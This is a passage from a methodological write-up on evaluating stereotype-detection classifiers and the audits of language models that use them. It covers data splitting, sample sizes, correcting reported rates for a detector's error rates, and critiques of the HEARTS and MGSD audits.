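Before splitting the data, designers should give each belief a family number. Every version of a sentence gets the same number, including paraphrases, the matching anti-stereotype and versions that use another name for the group. In StereoDetect, "coders" and "programmers" both count as names for software developers, so "Coders are nerdy" gets the same number as "Software developers are nerdy". A program can then randomly assign whole families to training, validation or test data, separately within each combination of group and dimension.

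Wu and colleagues stratified MGSD's split by domain and source. This keeps their proportions equal in the training and test data, but versions of the same sentence can still end up in both. A second test set should contain only groups absent from the training data, to measure how much worse the detector does on them.

### How many test sentences each domain needs

To measure an accuracy p with a margin of error m at 95% confidence, a domain needs about

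n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

| Aim | Sentences per domain |
|---|---|
| Measure an accuracy of 90% to within 5 points | 138 |
| Measure it to within 3 points | 384 |
| Measure it to within 2 points | 864 |
| Tell 85% from 90% with 80% power | 680 |
| The same, when comparing all ten pairs of five domains | 1,160 |

Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The last row uses the stricter threshold of 0.5% for each pair.

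The numbers apply to each error rate separately. Comparing recall takes 680 stereotypes per domain, and comparing false alarms takes 680 anti-stereotypes and 680 neutral sentences. That makes 2,040 test sentences per domain and 10,200 for five domains, which is more than the whole of StereoDetect. A smaller project could accept margins of 5 points, which takes about 2,070 test sentences across the five domains, and not try to rank domains with similar scores.

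Sentences about the same group tend to be easy or hard together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated sentences. If each group has k sentences and ρ is the correlation between results for sentences about the same group, n sentences are worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0.02, a dataset of 704 stereotypes provides as much information as about 257 independent ones if it covers eight groups, and about 496 if it covers 32. Adding groups is therefore better than writing more sentences about the same ones. This adjustment to the sample size matters for conclusions about gender stereotypes in general, but can be left out for conclusions about only the eight groups tested.

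### Where to add training data

Shejole and Bhattacharyya advise collecting more training data for domains with many trait dimensions, such as gender and profession. This can be expensive, and the cost grows with the number of both groups and dimensions. If each group needs ten sentences for each of three labels, and three annotators judge each sentence, adding one dimension takes 240 sentences and 720 judgements for eight gender groups, or 540 sentences and 1,620 judgements for StereoDetect's 18 professions.

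Extra data seems to improve accuracy mainly in the domain it covers. In the *HEARTS* tests, adding the LGBTQ+ and nationality sentences barely changed ALBERT-V2's score on the MGSD part, so more sentences about sexual orientation are unlikely to improve accuracy on gender much.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya did not test their recommendation, and adding sentences could fail to help if the real problem is faulty labels. Before paying for more sentences, developers can remove 200 training sentences from one domain at a time, retrain the detector several times and see how much that domain's validation score falls. If the score barely changes, adding similar sentences probably will not help much either, and the money may be better spent on relabelling. Developers who enlarge one domain may also have to reweight the others, and they should leave the test set unchanged so that scores before and after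 are comparable.

### How uneven accuracy distorts reported rates

Many users will have to work with a detector that is better in some domains than in others. Two properties determine how far its reported rates are off: sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of non-stereotypes that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of stereotypes in a text, the detector reports

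reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

When a detector's accuracy differs between two domains, they can appear to have different rates of stereotypes even if the true rates are the same. Suppose 20% of sentences in each domain are stereotypes. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95% in the first domain, the detector flags 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 23% of sentences. If both are 70% in the second, it flags 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 38%. Both rates are too high because false alarms among the many non-stereotypes outnumber the missed stereotypes. If 80% of the sentences in the second domain were stereotypes, the detector would flag 62%, which is too low.

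Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 20% in both domains. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for the similar problem of a language model grading other models' answers. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, already reports rates corrected this way.

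If the detector's error rates are the same in two populations, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by the denominator, often called J. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives this result for a classifier used in drug discovery. With 70% sensitivity and specificity, J is 0.4, so a true difference of ten points between two language models would appear as four points.

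### Limits of the correction

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of labelled sentences. With m₁ labelled stereotypes, m₀ labelled non-stereotypes and N sentences in the audit, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[R(1 − R)/N + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J²

where R is the reported rate, se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. In the example above, with 1,000 sentences in each domain and 100 labelled sentences of each kind, the margin of error is about 5 points in the first domain and 20 in the second. A corrected rate of 20%, give or take 20 points, is hardly informative.

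Reducing the second margin to 5 points would take about 1,370 labelled sentences of each kind, even with unlimited text to audit. Lee and colleagues show that an unequal split can be more efficient. Here, the best split is four non-stereotypes for every stereotype, which reduces the total from about 2,740 to 2,020. They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction.

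Each domain needs its own error rates. If an auditor averaged the two domains and used 82.5% for both sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rates would be 8.5% and 31.5%. The false gap between the domains would grow from 15 points to 23.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw judgements of a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false difference but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, because J for Gemma was only about 0.09.

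A method called PPI++ was more stable and got the direction right, although it put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. For a stereotype audit, it would start from the rate in a hand-labelled sample of the actual replies:

estimate = true rate in sample + λ × (reported rate in all replies − reported rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the detector is. It would be about 0.81 in the first domain of the example above and 0.27 in the second, so a poor detector has little influence on the result. However, each language model needs its own labelled sample in each domain.

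Error rates may also differ between the labelled sentences and the text under audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares peer reviews by people and AI systems, had no labelled pairs of human reviews, so it used error rates from other pairs. It describes the assumption that these rates carry over as plausible but untested. A stereotype detector's error rates on short crowdworker sentences may be an even less reliable guide to its errors on a chatbot's replies.

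Very low reported rates are also hard to interpret. If a domain's reported rate is below the detector's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. Auditors usually replace it with zero, but a zero does not prove that the text contains no stereotypes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that missed most faults in conversations with customer-service-style agents and reported none in one setting. Only human labels could show how many faults there were.

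### The HEARTS audit of 16 language models

Of the 35 prompts in the *HEARTS* audit, ten were about nationality and five about each of the other domains. *HEARTS* warns users to account for the uneven accuracy of its detector, ALBERT-V2, but reports the audit results as a single uncorrected rate per language model.

It is not possible to correct these rates properly, because *HEARTS* does not report sensitivity and specificity. Trying two plausible pairs of values shows how much depends on them:

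| Assumed error rates | Claude-3.5-Sonnet, reported 35% | LLaMA-3-70B, reported 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% | 25% | 63% |
| Sensitivity 77%, specificity 53% | 0% (the formula gives a negative rate) | 37% |

The second row uses the counts reconstructed earlier from the small sample of web text. The models rank in the same order in both rows, but their rates differ greatly.

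Even the ranking of the models is uncertain if the detector's errors depend on a model's wording. In the published examples for the prompt "The laotian immigrant came to the u.s. on a", the detector did not flag "student visa" from Claude-3.5-Sonnet but flagged "visa" as a stereotype for all three LLaMA models that wrote it. Arriving on a visa is no more stereotypical than arriving on a student visa. These are single examples, but they involve the lowest-scoring model and the highest-scoring family, so such errors could account for some of the difference in their scores.

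Pooling the domains can also create a false difference between models. If model A stereotypes in 60% of replies about LGBTQ+ people and 20% about gender, and model B does the reverse, both have a true average of 40%. A detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity on LGBTQ+ and 70% on gender would report 48.5% for A and 38.5% for B. Model A looks worse only because most of its stereotypes are in the domain where the detector works well.

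The small number of prompts is another limit. If the 1,050 replies were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 3 points. But the 30 completions of a prompt are often similar, and if each prompt's completions all received the same label, the margin would be almost 17 points. Comparisons between models are more precise because every model had the same prompts, but five prompts are too few to say much about any one domain.

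The prompts may also encourage stereotypes, since they are the openings of stereotypical sentences. King and colleagues used ALBERT-V2 to check that the prompts were neutral, but "The Comorans were known for their" passed, although it is hard to complete without generalising about Comorans. The audit therefore measures how models complete leading sentences, and they may stereotype more or less often in normal use.

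### The MGSD audit of GPT models

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with about 200 prompts per domain. They took the highest stereotype score of any sentence in each passage and averaged these scores, rather than counting flagged replies. They then compared the average with the equivalent score for the "unrelated" label.

| Model | Race | Gender | Profession | Religion | Unrelated |
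|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.623 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.598 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4 | 0.729 | 0.581 | 0.680 | 0.652 | 0.834 |

GPT-4's stereotype scores are higher than GPT-2's in all four domains. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models are less biased because they subtract the "unrelated" score, which rose even more. They interpret that rise as a tendency to write neutral text. However, most of the unrelated sentences in the detector's training data were irrelevant or nonsensical, so it is unclear what a high unrelated score means for fluent text from GPT-4.

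Taking the highest score in each passage also inflates the scores of long passages. If a detector wrongly gives a high score to 5% of harmless sentences, a harmless five-sentence passage has a 23% chance of getting a high score, and a ten-sentence passage has a 40% chance. If one model writes longer passages than another, the extra length would therefore raise its stereotype scores.

The detector's accuracy may partly explain the differences between domains. Race has the highest score for every model, and the detector's F1 is also highest there. Gender has the lowest score for two of the three models, and the detector is relatively weak in that domain. A detector that misses more gender stereotypes could produce this pattern even if the models stereotype equally in both domains.

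The correction formula does not apply to these results, because it needs yes-or-no labels and Wu and colleagues warn that their scores are not true probabilities. A new audit could choose a cut-off score and count the passages with at least one flagged sentence. It would then need error rates for whole passages, because *Catching One in Five* cautions against combining a rate measured on one unit with error rates measured on another.

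### Separate thresholds for each domain

A detector normally flags a sentence when its stereotype probability is above 50%, but developers can choose a different threshold for each domain. For example, they could set each threshold so that the detector flags 5% of the non-stereotypes in that domain's validation data. This would stop it from raising more false alarms about some groups than others.

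However, equal false-alarm rates do not make the detector equally accurate across domains. In the second domain of the earlier example, sensitivity and specificity were both 70%. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until specificity reaches 95% lowers sensitivity to about 28%. With a true rate of 20% in both domains, the detector now flags about 10% of cases in the second domain and still flags 23% in the first. The second domain therefore appears to contain less stereotyping than the first, when before the change it appeared to contain more. J has also fallen from 0.40 to 0.23 in the second domain, which makes any correction less precise.

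The best threshold depends on the purpose. A company that removes flagged posts might want equal false-alarm rates across domains, whereas one that sends them to human reviewers might prefer equal sensitivity. For estimating how common stereotypes are, a better choice is the threshold that gives the most precise corrected rate in each domain.

Setting a separate threshold for each domain requires plenty of validation data. If 5 of 100 non-stereotypes score above a threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate occupations, recommends measuring performance again on separate data after tuning and reporting results for a range of thresholds. The system must also identify the domain of each new sentence, which is difficult when the sentence is about a group, such as grandfathers, that could belong to two domains.

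### Abstaining on unknown groups

No threshold helps if the detector has no information about what people believe about a group. Shejole and Bhattacharyya propose a system that first sets neutral sentences aside, then identifies the target group in the rest. It passes a sentence to the stereotype classifier only if the training data or an outside source has information about that group. Otherwise it gives no answer. They describe this design but test only a classifier that always answers.

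Restricting the detector to groups in its training data would be too cautious, since their classifier correctly labelled a stereotype about Asians that it could not have learned from its training sentences. Developers can use the test set of unseen groups to check whether abstaining is worthwhile. If the detector does almost as well on those groups as on familiar ones, abstaining mostly discards correct answers. If it does much worse, developers could add information about the missing groups or send sentences about them to people who know the society.

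Reported results should also include how often the system abstains. If a system skips 300 of 1,000 sentences and correctly finds that 70 of the other 700 contain stereotypes, the rate of stereotypes among the sentences it judged is 10%, but the rate for the whole text could be anything from 7% to 37%. If the system skips more sentences in some domains than in others, the domains' rates are not comparable until people have labelled a random sample of the skipped sentences in each domain.
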